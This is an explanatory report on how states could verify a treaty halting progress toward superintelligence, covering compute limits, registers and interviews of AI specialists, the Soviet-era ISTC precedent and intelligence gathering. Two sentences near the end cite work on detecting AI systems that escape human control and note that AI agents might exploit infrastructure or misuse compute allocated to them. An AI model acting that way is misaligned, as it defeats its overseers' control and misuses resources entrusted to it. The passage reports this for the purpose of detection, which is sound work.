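# Checking compliance with limits on AI research through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

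## What would have to be checked

Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies say they want to. Some researchers fear that it would lead to human extinction, and have proposed that states agree to halt progress towards it until someone knows how to build it safely. Such an agreement would need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that gives one state justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Most of the detailed verification proposals concern computer chips, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories make. Some proposals would also limit research, which is much harder to observe. To check research in another country, a state has to find out what particular people are working on, possibly without entering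 their laboratories or reading their code.

### The limits on chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join over time. The two countries form an Executive Council, which oversees an international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, that receives declarations and coordinates checks. The halt might last for decades, during which people could keep using today's AI systems.

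The draft limits the computation used to train AI systems as a substitute for limiting what the systems can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training. It measures computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval for them and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers had already exceeded the 10^24 limit when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

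Inspectors can only count operations on chips that they know about. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which very few individuals would spend. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. On optimistic assumptions about how fully the chips are used, 16 of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could thus exceed the lower limit undetected, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Scher and colleagues describe all these figures as best guesses that would need further study.

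States may be able to check rules of this sort. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort to develop and install the equipment.

### Why the chip limits do not hold on their own

All of this uses computation as a stand-in for capability, but the computation needed for a given capability falls as researchers find better algorithms (better model designs and training methods). The draft relies on Anson Ho and others' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for its estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3 a year on average.

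Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests of ability on a single scale. This let them compare systems that had never taken the same test. They estimated the yearly fall at about 6 times, with a very wide range around that figure, and described their results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, found published estimates from 3 to 60 times.

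Even the low figure wears the chip limit down quickly. If a training run needs N chips today, and the computation required falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run of the same length needs N / r^t chips. Take a cluster of 432 H100s, which on the draft's own assumptions reaches the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 27 days:

| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls 3 times a year | Chips needed if it falls 6 times a year |
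|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432 | 432 |
| 1 | 144 | 72 |
| 2 | 48 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, training that took 432 chips will take 16 after three years. Anyone could then produce a model as capable as one the treaty bans today, in 27 days and on a cluster that no inspector has a right to see. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, this becomes possible before the end of the second year.

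A constant yearly rate is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments which suggest that the gains depend heavily on the scale of training. The 2024 work implied a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. But for very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. If gains are that much smaller at small scale, the table exaggerates the danger from small clusters. It is hard to say by how much, because even 16 modern chips do a million times more computation in a week than those very small runs used.

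The same experiments also raise a different worry, that progress can come in jumps, which give treaty authorities little time to adjust a threshold. At 2023 levels of computation, the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Scher and colleagues make the same point, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need so little computation that a limit on chips would hardly affect them.

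The coalition could lower the limit every year, but only for a while. If the computation needed for a violation falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips becomes about five after one year and fewer than two after two, and the authorities would soon have to monitor home computers. The draft describes this as probably impossible and morally undesirable in any case. Enforcement would also predictably fail at finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements to see which would stop working as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. Watching chips in known facilities and tracking new ones from the factory held up fairly well. Finding hidden chips did not, because a small facility is hard to tell apart from the many other buildings around it.

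The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress by limiting research. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. States can find and dismantle a hidden cluster, but they have no comparable way to withdraw a training method that people already know.

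### The research that the draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft applies to research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or would undermine the checks on the agreement. Four kinds of work fall under it:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the computation needed;
- methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for getting round the FLOP limits;
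- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications stays legal as long as it does not advance general capability, and the draft encourages it. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Everything on the list of four is restricted research, which a division of the Technical Body sorts into two classes, banned and controlled. Nobody may carry out banned research. Controlled research may go on, but the state where it happens must monitor it and open it to the division's review. (In his later paper, discussed below, Scher uses "restricted" for the banned class alone.) States must also refrain from helping with banned research anywhere. Under the draft, funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing all count as help. The list of kinds of help is this long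 because a company in one country can hire a researcher in a second who runs experiments on chips in a third.

Compliance with Article VIII is hard to check partly because its boundaries can move. The division can change which research is restricted and which of the two classes it belongs to. In urgent cases the head of the Technical Body can make such changes immediately, for thirty days, before the Executive Council has to approve them. Some power like this seems unavoidable in a field that develops so fast. But it means that a project may be legal in March and banned in April, so investigators must establish when someone did the work as well as what it was. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" also make compliance harder to check, because researchers often cannot tell beforehand how much a new method will achieve.

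Limits on research are less common in this literature than limits on hardware. Barnett modelled his plan for restraining AI on the draft, and it includes limits on research in nearly the same form. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the international agreements proposed so far rely largely on controlling hardware. Of the eight proposals they compared, five would protect whistleblowers and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two would monitor where researchers work, and Aaron Scher is the lead author of both. The comparison lists even these measures as ways of finding hidden chips. The detailed case for policing research thus comes mostly from one institute, and agreement among its papers is not independent support.

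The main objection is that governments should not ban research, because a ban sacrifices knowledge that might have done good, invites officials to judge ideas, and requires surveillance of people who have harmed nobody. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they accept that repressive governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers. They reply that AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so it would keep improving if a halt stopped only one of them. They hope the restriction can be narrow and do negligible damage outside AI, though they admit it may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

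The reply is a good argument about means, and the arithmetic above supports it. But someone who rejects the aim, because they think the danger of superintelligence is remote or would settle for a pause of a few months, can grant every step and still oppose Article VIII. The reply also doesn't show that the restriction would stay narrow in practice. The authors' closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. A magazine challenged it in 1979 by preparing to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

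### Possible violators and ways to find them

Making research a crime would end much of it without any inspection, since most researchers want lawful jobs and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and he labels the figure speculative. Verification is for what remains. He has three kinds of possible violator in mind:

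- A covert state project has expert security and perhaps a secret data centre, and other governments may not know that it exists.
- A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is highly skilled at building AI and generally obeys the law.
- A small independent group, for instance of academics who reject the ban on principle, has few resources and will make slow progress unless it hits on a new approach.

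These call for different kinds of check. A company can declare its work and let inspectors in, and the question is then whether it has shown them everything. With a covert state project or an independent group, the authorities must first discover that there is anything to inspect. Auditors and code reviews are no help against an organisation that nobody has identified, and so the search for hidden work falls mainly to non-invasive methods, meaning checks that need no access to a laboratory's premises, code or devices. (A method can be non-invasive in this sense and still intrude badly on a person, as anyone whose messages a foreign agency reads would agree.)

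Checks on compliance would rely mainly on three methods. States can look for signs of banned research using satellites, intercepted communications, financial records, informants and published sources. Officials can interview people who used to do restricted research, or who now work close to it, about their current activities. Whistleblower programmes can offer insiders a secure way to report violations, with protection from retaliation and possibly money or asylum. All three methods are more practical because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to advance the most capable systems. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. This is an informal judgement based on experience in other fields, because no state has yet tried to verify a ban on AI research.

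### What good verification must deliver

Violations have to be detected early enough to act on. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) points out that if a state learns of a forbidden training run only after the model has been finished and copied, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. Forbidden research has to be detected even earlier, because an algorithmic secret is often small enough for a person to remember, and a discovery may spread before anybody trains a large model with it. A covert project therefore needs to be caught while it is recruiting staff and running experiments.

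The checks must also produce few false accusations. If officials examine 20,000 specialists and wrongly suspect one in a hundred, 200 innocent people come under suspicion. False accusations between states are more dangerous. Under the draft agreement, according to MIRI's *Summary*, members with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. A government that acted on a mistaken report could start the conflict that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

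Finally, verification must expose few secrets unrelated to the agreement. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures one side also reveals the other's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis. Non-invasive methods ease this problem for laboratories because no foreign inspector sees their code, but they provide less certainty. Even together, an interview and a satellite photograph may not show whether a team is doing controlled or banned research.

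No technical standard settles how much of that doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Daley, both numbers were political rather than seismological judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty that states signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

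### The diplomatic position

No international agreement in force limits AI research in this way. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Daley's essay of August 2026 describes a hypothetical US-China agreement that would only require each side to declare its large training runs and open them to monitoring.

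The two governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's research. They resemble an early step in the path to adoption that MIRI sketches, in which senior officials on both sides open secure lines of communication and begin to notify each other of major training runs before talks on verifiable limits start.

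## Finding and keeping track of the specialists

Officials have to know who the researchers are before they can interview them or follow their careers. An agreement therefore needs a register, an up-to-date list of the specialists whose work its authorities follow. Its length depends on how many people could materially advance the most capable AI systems. Estimates range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions, mostly because they count different things.

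### How many specialists there are

The most useful estimate is about 5,000, for the research staff of the leading AI companies. Scher and colleagues arrived at it by counting names. Companies that release a model often publish a list of the people who worked on it, and six of these lists contain 2,708 names between them:

| Model | Developer | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
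| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

Scher and colleagues raised the total from 2,708 to about 5,000 to account for Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail for a count, and for other companies that may also employ people with the necessary skills. That is a large addition to make without data. The total would be about 5,000 if Anthropic and xAI each had as many contributors as Google (2,708 + 2 × 1,135 = 4,978), but about 3,600 if each had only the average of the six lists, about 450.

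The lists may count some people twice. Gemini 1.5 dates from early 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, so someone who moved from Google to OpenAI in between may appear on both lists. Each company also decides whom to credit, so a list may include managers, lawyers and people who labelled data. Google's list supplies 42% of the names, perhaps partly because Google credits people more freely. If a tenth of all the names were duplicates and a fifth of the rest belonged to non-technical staff, about 1,950 specialists would be left. The number of missing specialists is harder to estimate, because the lists leave out everyone the companies have hired since and there seems to be no newer public count. Scher, writing in 2026, reused the 2025 figures, though he considered tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the people who matter to frontier AI.

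A much smaller group may do the critical work. Scher and colleagues estimate that it numbers in the hundreds, based on a 2025 interview with David Luan, who headed Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab. Luan put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150". This is one manager's opinion about who he would trust to lead a very expensive project. Many more people could contribute to such a project, and a government in a hurry might well accept leaders Luan would reject.

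The larger estimates include people with weaker ties to frontier research. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but they include students and researchers who work only on narrow applications. Ten of the main AI hardware companies employ 896,000 people, which Scher and colleagues round to a million. More than half of those work for Samsung and Huawei, which make many other products besides AI chips, and perhaps only a few thousand researchers are crucial to chip progress. For hardware, Scher and colleagues suggest that watching companies would be cheaper than watching individuals, because a small group of rogue engineers could hardly build its own chip factory.

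The broadest group, people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI, numbers somewhere between several million and several tens of millions. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. Very few of these people could improve on the best existing systems.

### Why these people are identifiable

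Most frontier specialists can be identified from public information. They sign papers and model reports, speak at conferences, and work or used to work for a small number of companies. Those companies also have internal records of who ran which experiments, and an agreement could require them to hand over these records.

Experience with very large training runs most distinguishes these specialists. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so finding the good ones takes large experiments. Researchers learn through practice to judge which ideas will work at scale, and only organisations with thousands of chips can offer that practice.

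Yet people can make important contributions without that experience. An earlier analysis by Barnett, which Scher also cites, found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A register that included only people who had worked on large training runs would miss some of those who could develop such innovations.

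### Building the register

Article IX of the draft agreement, which covers verification of the research limits, identifies two groups to follow: people who used to work on restricted topics and people who now work in adjacent areas. Each state must have a domestic agency that knows the researchers in those adjacent areas and tells them what is restricted. The article does not rank these people by importance or give criteria for adding or removing names.

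Tiers would help, because the people who direct the largest training runs deserve far more attention than the average conference-goer. The register could be arranged as follows, with sizes taken from the estimates above and frequencies chosen only for illustration:

| Tier | Who belongs in it | People | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | People who directed very large training runs or designed the main methods used in them | 300 | Immediate notice of a new job; an interview every three months |
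| Frontier staff | Other technical staff, past and present, of companies that trained the most capable models | 4,700 | Yearly confirmation of employment; a yearly interview |
| Adjacent researchers | People who publish or work in neighbouring fields | 65,000 | Public sources; interviews with one in ten each year |

Entry should depend on things a person has done that officials can document. For frontier staff, the test might be a technical job at a company that has trained a model above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. For adjacent researchers, it might be recent published work on methods for training general-purpose models. Scher's definition of a high-risk researcher is a good guide. It covers people who are relatively likely to carry out impactful banned research, for instance because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the relevant expertise and resources. Opinions about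 the agreement are a poor criterion because they would bring in many people who could not do such research and would give others a reason to stay silent.

Deciding whom to remove from the list is more difficult. Officials should delete people who have died or were listed by mistake. A long absence from the field is a reason to move someone to a lower tier, with fewer interviews, but a weak reason to remove them. Researchers' knowledge becomes outdated while the field keeps moving, and someone who left in 2023 has by now missed several generations of models. But if the halt succeeds, the best methods of the year it began will still be the best ten years later, and someone who knew them then will still have most of the necessary knowledge.

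A researcher's home state has the best information for compiling the list of specialists, from tax records and company files. But the list is meant to help check that state's compliance, and a government with a covert project would leave the project's staff off. The draft provides for the United States and China to run independent verification efforts, and each could compile its own list of specialists worldwide from publications, company histories and intelligence.

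Officials can also use two independent lists to estimate how many specialists are on neither, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that American officials list 4,000 specialists and Chinese officials list 3,500, and that 2,800 names are on both lists. The Chinese list then contains 70% of the American names. If it also contains 70% of all specialists, there are 3,500 / 0.7 = 5,000 specialists. The two lists together name 4,700 different people, so about 300 are missing. The method assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. In practice, both governments would find the well-published researchers and overlook the obscure ones, so the true number missing would be higher.

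### How many interviewers it would take

Interviews would take more staff time than any other use of the register, so they set a practical limit on its size. Suppose officials interview in pairs, and each pair sees two people a day for 200 days a year. Each pair could then interview 400 people a year, so interviewing P people once a year would take P / 400 pairs, or P / 200 interviewers.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
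|---|---|---|
| Frontier company staff | 5,000 | 25 |
| Conference attendees | 70,000 | 350 |
| Hardware company employees | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| People with basic AI skills (a low estimate) | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out travel, interpreters, preparation and checking what people have said. If including that work multiplied the staff time for each interview by ten, interviewing 5,000 specialists would take 250 staff and interviewing 70,000 would take 3,500. Both numbers would double if the United States and China each insisted on seeing everyone, since Article IX gives the job of interviewing to both.

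The tiers reduce the number of interviews considerably. Interviewing 300 people four times a year, 4,700 people once a year and a tenth of 65,000 people once a year takes 12,400 interviews, which 62 interviewers could conduct under the original assumptions. A modest international staff could therefore cover tens of thousands of specialists, but no plausible budget would be enough to cover ten million.

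### Following where specialists work

Between interviews, the authorities can follow changes of job. Article IX lists "monitoring of the employment status" of the people in its two groups among the measures the Technical Body could adopt. Another version of the text, *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), also covers their "whereabouts". An employment record contains a person's employer and job title. A record of whereabouts might also show that six specialists with unrelated employers keep travelling to the same small town, but officials would have to track the movements of thousands of people who have broken no rule.

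Neither version explains how the monitoring would work. In the simplest arrangement, specialists or their employers would report each change of job, and officials would compare the reports with payroll and tax records and with what people publish. One resignation means little, so officials would look for patterns, such as several people with complementary skills joining the same obscure company, or a prolific author who stops publishing and has no visible new employer.

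Such patterns would be hard to see at first, because a ban on frontier research would put many specialists out of work within weeks, and for a time nearly everyone on the register would be changing jobs. Officials would need to record who worked where before the ban took effect in order to account for each person later. The method also works less well for smaller projects. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Six people leaving a company for the same new employer might attract attention, but two probably would not.

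Employment monitoring cannot detect second jobs or evening work. This was the main weakness of the programme that Scher and colleagues cite as the precedent for such monitoring.

### The International Science and Technology Center

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay, and other governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States responded by founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* dates the founding agreement to 1992 and its provisional entry into force to March 1994. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

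The US Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined both centres in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). Scientists proposed civilian projects, such as a new cancer drug or a way of cleaning up pollution. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify that the senior members of the team had weapons expertise. American officials then reviewed it for scientific merit and military uses. For example, they turned down a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. If a project went ahead, the centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage in Russia was about $4.

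The centres checked this work fairly carefully. At least once during each project, staff spent a day at the institute, interviewed scientists confidentially and compared timesheets with financial reports. GAO looked at 35 projects and found that the centres were following their own procedures. The worst violation that officials at the Ukrainian centre could recall was a scientist claiming pay for time he had spent in hospital.

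But the centres had no right to know what the scientists did with the rest of their time. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for 100 days or fewer, and nearly half for 50 days or fewer. The project agreements did not stop them from doing weapons research for their institutes on other days. Auditors could see only the records of the funded projects, and had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. The State Department told GAO that tracking the scientists outside the programme would be impractical.

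The centres also had no reliable count of the people they were trying to reach. Their officials estimated that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked in the Soviet Union when it collapsed. By the end of 2000 the United States had funded work for about 9,700 of them, which GAO put at 12% to 32% of the total. The State Department could not independently verify the expertise that the home governments certified. It also wanted to reach senior scientists at four Russian military institutes that worked on biological weapons, but the institutes never submitted a proposal, so the scientists never took part. A register of AI specialists that relied on each state to name its own people would have the same gap, probably in the places that mattered most.

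The ISTC is therefore a weak precedent for keeping track of specialists, but a better one for giving them other work. Payment also helps with monitoring, because people who depend on a grant have a reason to stay in touch and report on their work. ISTC figures published in 2022 show more than 76,000 grants to scientists and over $1.4 billion in funding across 28 years. In 2010, according to NTI, the centre gave $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, or about $2,300 each. AI specialists would cost far more. Paying 5,000 of them $200,000 each, which may well be less than they earn now, would cost $1 billion a year.

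A payment scheme can also attract people it was not meant for. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported criticism that a related programme at the US Energy Department had funded a younger generation of weapons scientists. An AI scheme could limit this by paying only people who were already specialists when the agreement began, so that the payments would give nobody a reason to become one afterwards.

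The ISTC had access to Russia only as long as Russia wanted its money. President Medvedev signed a decree in 2010 confirming that Russia intended to leave, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. According to Schweitzer (2012), Russia's explanation was that the centre had accomplished its mission and that the country no longer needed foreign programmes that penetrated its security establishment. Neither the United States nor China needs foreign money to support its AI researchers, so any right to keep track of those researchers would have to come from an obligation in the agreement.

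### Whether payment changes what specialists are willing to do

In the early 2000s two American researchers surveyed Russian scientists to find out whether Western grants made them less likely to work in "rogue" states. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported that a fifth of those surveyed would consider doing so. Deborah Yarsike Ball had described the survey's design in a December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* It covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Of the grant recipients, 12% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of those who had applied unsuccessfully or never applied.

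With about 300 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that large. But the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home or closer ties with Western colleagues, and either could have made North Korea less attractive. According to a conference paper with the same title as the lecture, grants from Russian sources had no such effect. If that is right, the extra income alone does not explain the difference. Contact with the West may have changed people's attitudes, or Western funders may have picked people who already held those attitudes.

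There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for it, so the programme was funding an evaluation of its own success. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed the scientists there, though the abstract of the 2005 article describes the respondents as "Russian WMD scientists". The lecture's figures are also slightly inconsistent. If half the respondents had grants, rates of 12% and 25% average to 18.5%, but Ball gave the overall figure as 21%. Weighting or missing answers may explain the gap, which hardly affects the conclusion.

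The survey measured what people said they would consider doing, and few of them seem to have done it. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000), a book about technology and security in post-Soviet Russia, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had so far sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The survey's figure of one in five therefore can't be used as the base rate for AI specialists, which is the share who would be breaking the rules before anyone checked. Applying it to a register of 5,000 specialists would make 1,000 of them suspects.

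One of its findings matters for the design of a register. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than those who had not. If AI specialists are similar, a person's tier indicates how much damage they could do but doesn't predict whether they would do it, and officials would be wrong to treat the core tier as a list of likely offenders.

### How a register goes out of date

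Publications will miss some specialists from the start, because not every company names its staff, and any company can stop doing so. They identify even fewer of the people who have spent their careers in military or intelligence laboratories. Access to company records would fill part of this gap. Governments would probably resist opening military personnel files to a foreign state, so each side would depend on its own intelligence to identify specialists in those laboratories.

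A halt might last decades, and newcomers to the field would be a growing problem over that time. If a tenth of the specialists leave each year and newcomers replace them, a register that nobody updates will be missing 41% of the current specialists after five years (1 − 0.9^5). The newcomers may also think differently from older specialists. In Ball and Gerber's survey, older scientists were less willing to work for rogue states. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later article based on the same data, found that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic views of a scientist's responsibilities. The pattern may not hold for AI, because Russia in the 1990s was an unusual place to begin a scientific career.

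The agreement would slow turnover in the most important tier. Once training runs above 10^24 FLOP were illegal, nobody could lawfully gain experience of running them, so the people who already have it would form an almost closed group that the authorities could list once and track over time. When the Technical Body approves runs below that limit, it could require developers to name the technical staff, which would add newcomers to the register as they acquired the relevant skills. The authorities would still need to rebuild the list of adjacent researchers regularly from new publications and university records. The whole register would become less useful to the extent that AI systems took over the research.

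Outsiders with a different approach are the hardest to list in advance. Article VIII can restrict work in any branch of AI, and Scher and colleagues mention genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) and systems modelled on the brain as approaches that might eventually need restricting. They acknowledge that such a project might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Its members may never have worked for an AI company or published on training methods, so no reasonable entry criterion would identify them in advance. Broadening the criterion enough to include them would mean registering millions of programmers, which is impossible given the staffing figures. The authorities could add such people only after someone noticed their work, perhaps because they published it or a colleague reported it.

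## Gathering intelligence on hidden research

States would use their intelligence services to find out what people on the register are working on and to discover undeclared projects. Scher distinguishes watching people and organisations that could plausibly do banned research from finding projects that outsiders don't know exist. Watching is easier because analysts already know whose hiring, spending and messages to examine.

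### Watching known people and organisations

When analysts have a known target, they can work out what is normal for it and look for departures. Suppose a company that used to train frontier models declares that it now only serves its old ones to customers. It still needs engineers, chips and electricity, but it has little reason to hire people who design training methods, or to rent extra chips in a month when customer traffic is flat. If it does both, its declaration deserves a closer look.

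Most clues would come from five kinds of source, and each clue can have an innocent explanation:

| Source | What it might reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | A researcher is working close to a restricted method, or has suddenly stopped publishing | Permitted work in a neighbouring field; illness, a new job or ordinary commercial secrecy |
| Hiring | People with complementary skills are gathering at one employer | A company building a medical or robotics product needs the same skills |
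| Payments | Someone is buying or renting more AI chips than their declared work requires | Rising customer demand, or a lawful scientific project |
| Human sources | An insider or acquaintance describes what a project is for | A misunderstanding, a grudge or a wish to be paid |
| Intercepted communications | Colleagues are discussing experiments and results | Controlled research, or talk about work done before the ban |

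Only human sources and intercepted messages are likely to show directly what a project is for, and even a recorded conversation may be ambiguous. Two engineers who discuss halving the cost of a training run could be doing banned research, or controlled research that their government monitors. An analyst needs technical details and a date to tell which, because the classification of research can change. Encryption will often hide the content of a message but not who contacted whom. Records of these contacts might show that eight specialists with no common employer talk every day, but the specialists may just be friends.

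A human source is someone inside or near a project who passes information to a foreign intelligence service. Sources can describe plans that nobody has written down. But recruiting them is slow, and careful project leaders tell staff only what their jobs require. Scher also counts interviews with researchers and people close to them as human intelligence.

Financial intelligence works best on large purchases. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that analysts could compare bank records with customs data. American banks already file reports on suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s one of these reports led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and they seized more than $100 million.

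Research can cost far less than that, because many algorithmic innovations take fewer than eight H100s to develop. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, eight of them cost about $17,000 a month (8 × $3 × 720 hours), an unremarkable bill for a small software company. A researcher who misuses an employer's chips pays nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, notes that AI agents might similarly exploit existing infrastructure or misuse computing capacity allocated to them, and calls for dedicated research into which financial traces investigators could detect.

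### Finding unknown projects

When nobody has identified a project, analysts have to start by looking for the people, chips and facilities it would need. The register may show that some specialists have dropped out of sight. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports to a region that exceeds what its declared facilities could use.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each of those were equivalent to an H100, they could fill 62,500 clusters of 16. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A separate Epoch AI survey, which looked only for large data centres, identified facilities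 housing 15% of the chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. An automated classifier they cite missed four facilities in its sample, apparently because each drew less than 10 megawatts. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. Satellites might therefore catch a covert state project when it begins large training runs, but probably not while it is still testing ideas.

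Combining weak clues can narrow the search. Suppose that 10,000 small companies rent AI chips, that 1% of them have recently hired someone on the register, and that 5% of those have no visible product. That leaves five companies, which an intelligence service could investigate thoroughly. But the search would miss a covert project that lacked one of the three features, and secretive young companies with lawful plans might have all three. Analysts also have to check that their clues are independent. Several reports that come from one person are worth little more than one report, as American agencies discovered with Curveball, an informant on Iraq.

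### What researchers publish and what they stop publishing

Some violators might not hide their research. Scher points out that people who reject the ban on principle might publish their results or organise events, and that analysts could find them by reading public material. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and routinely analyses scientific literature as part of that work.

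Reading published papers has exposed undeclared research. In 2004 the IAEA examined papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority and found signs of nuclear experiments that Egypt had not reported. Egypt said it had understood its reporting duties differently, and the case did not uncover a weapons programme. The scientists had published because they, or their employers, saw nothing to conceal. Literature searches are good at finding work that nobody is trying to hide, including violations by researchers who have misunderstood the rules.

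*Signals in the Noise* proposes an automated system for gathering publicly available information about AI, modelled on the IAEA's collection of open sources. It would combine research papers, developers' safety documents and activity on software-sharing sites with news of chip purchases, export-control notices and commercial satellite images. It is meant to detect AI systems out of human control, but analysts looking for banned research would want much of the same material.

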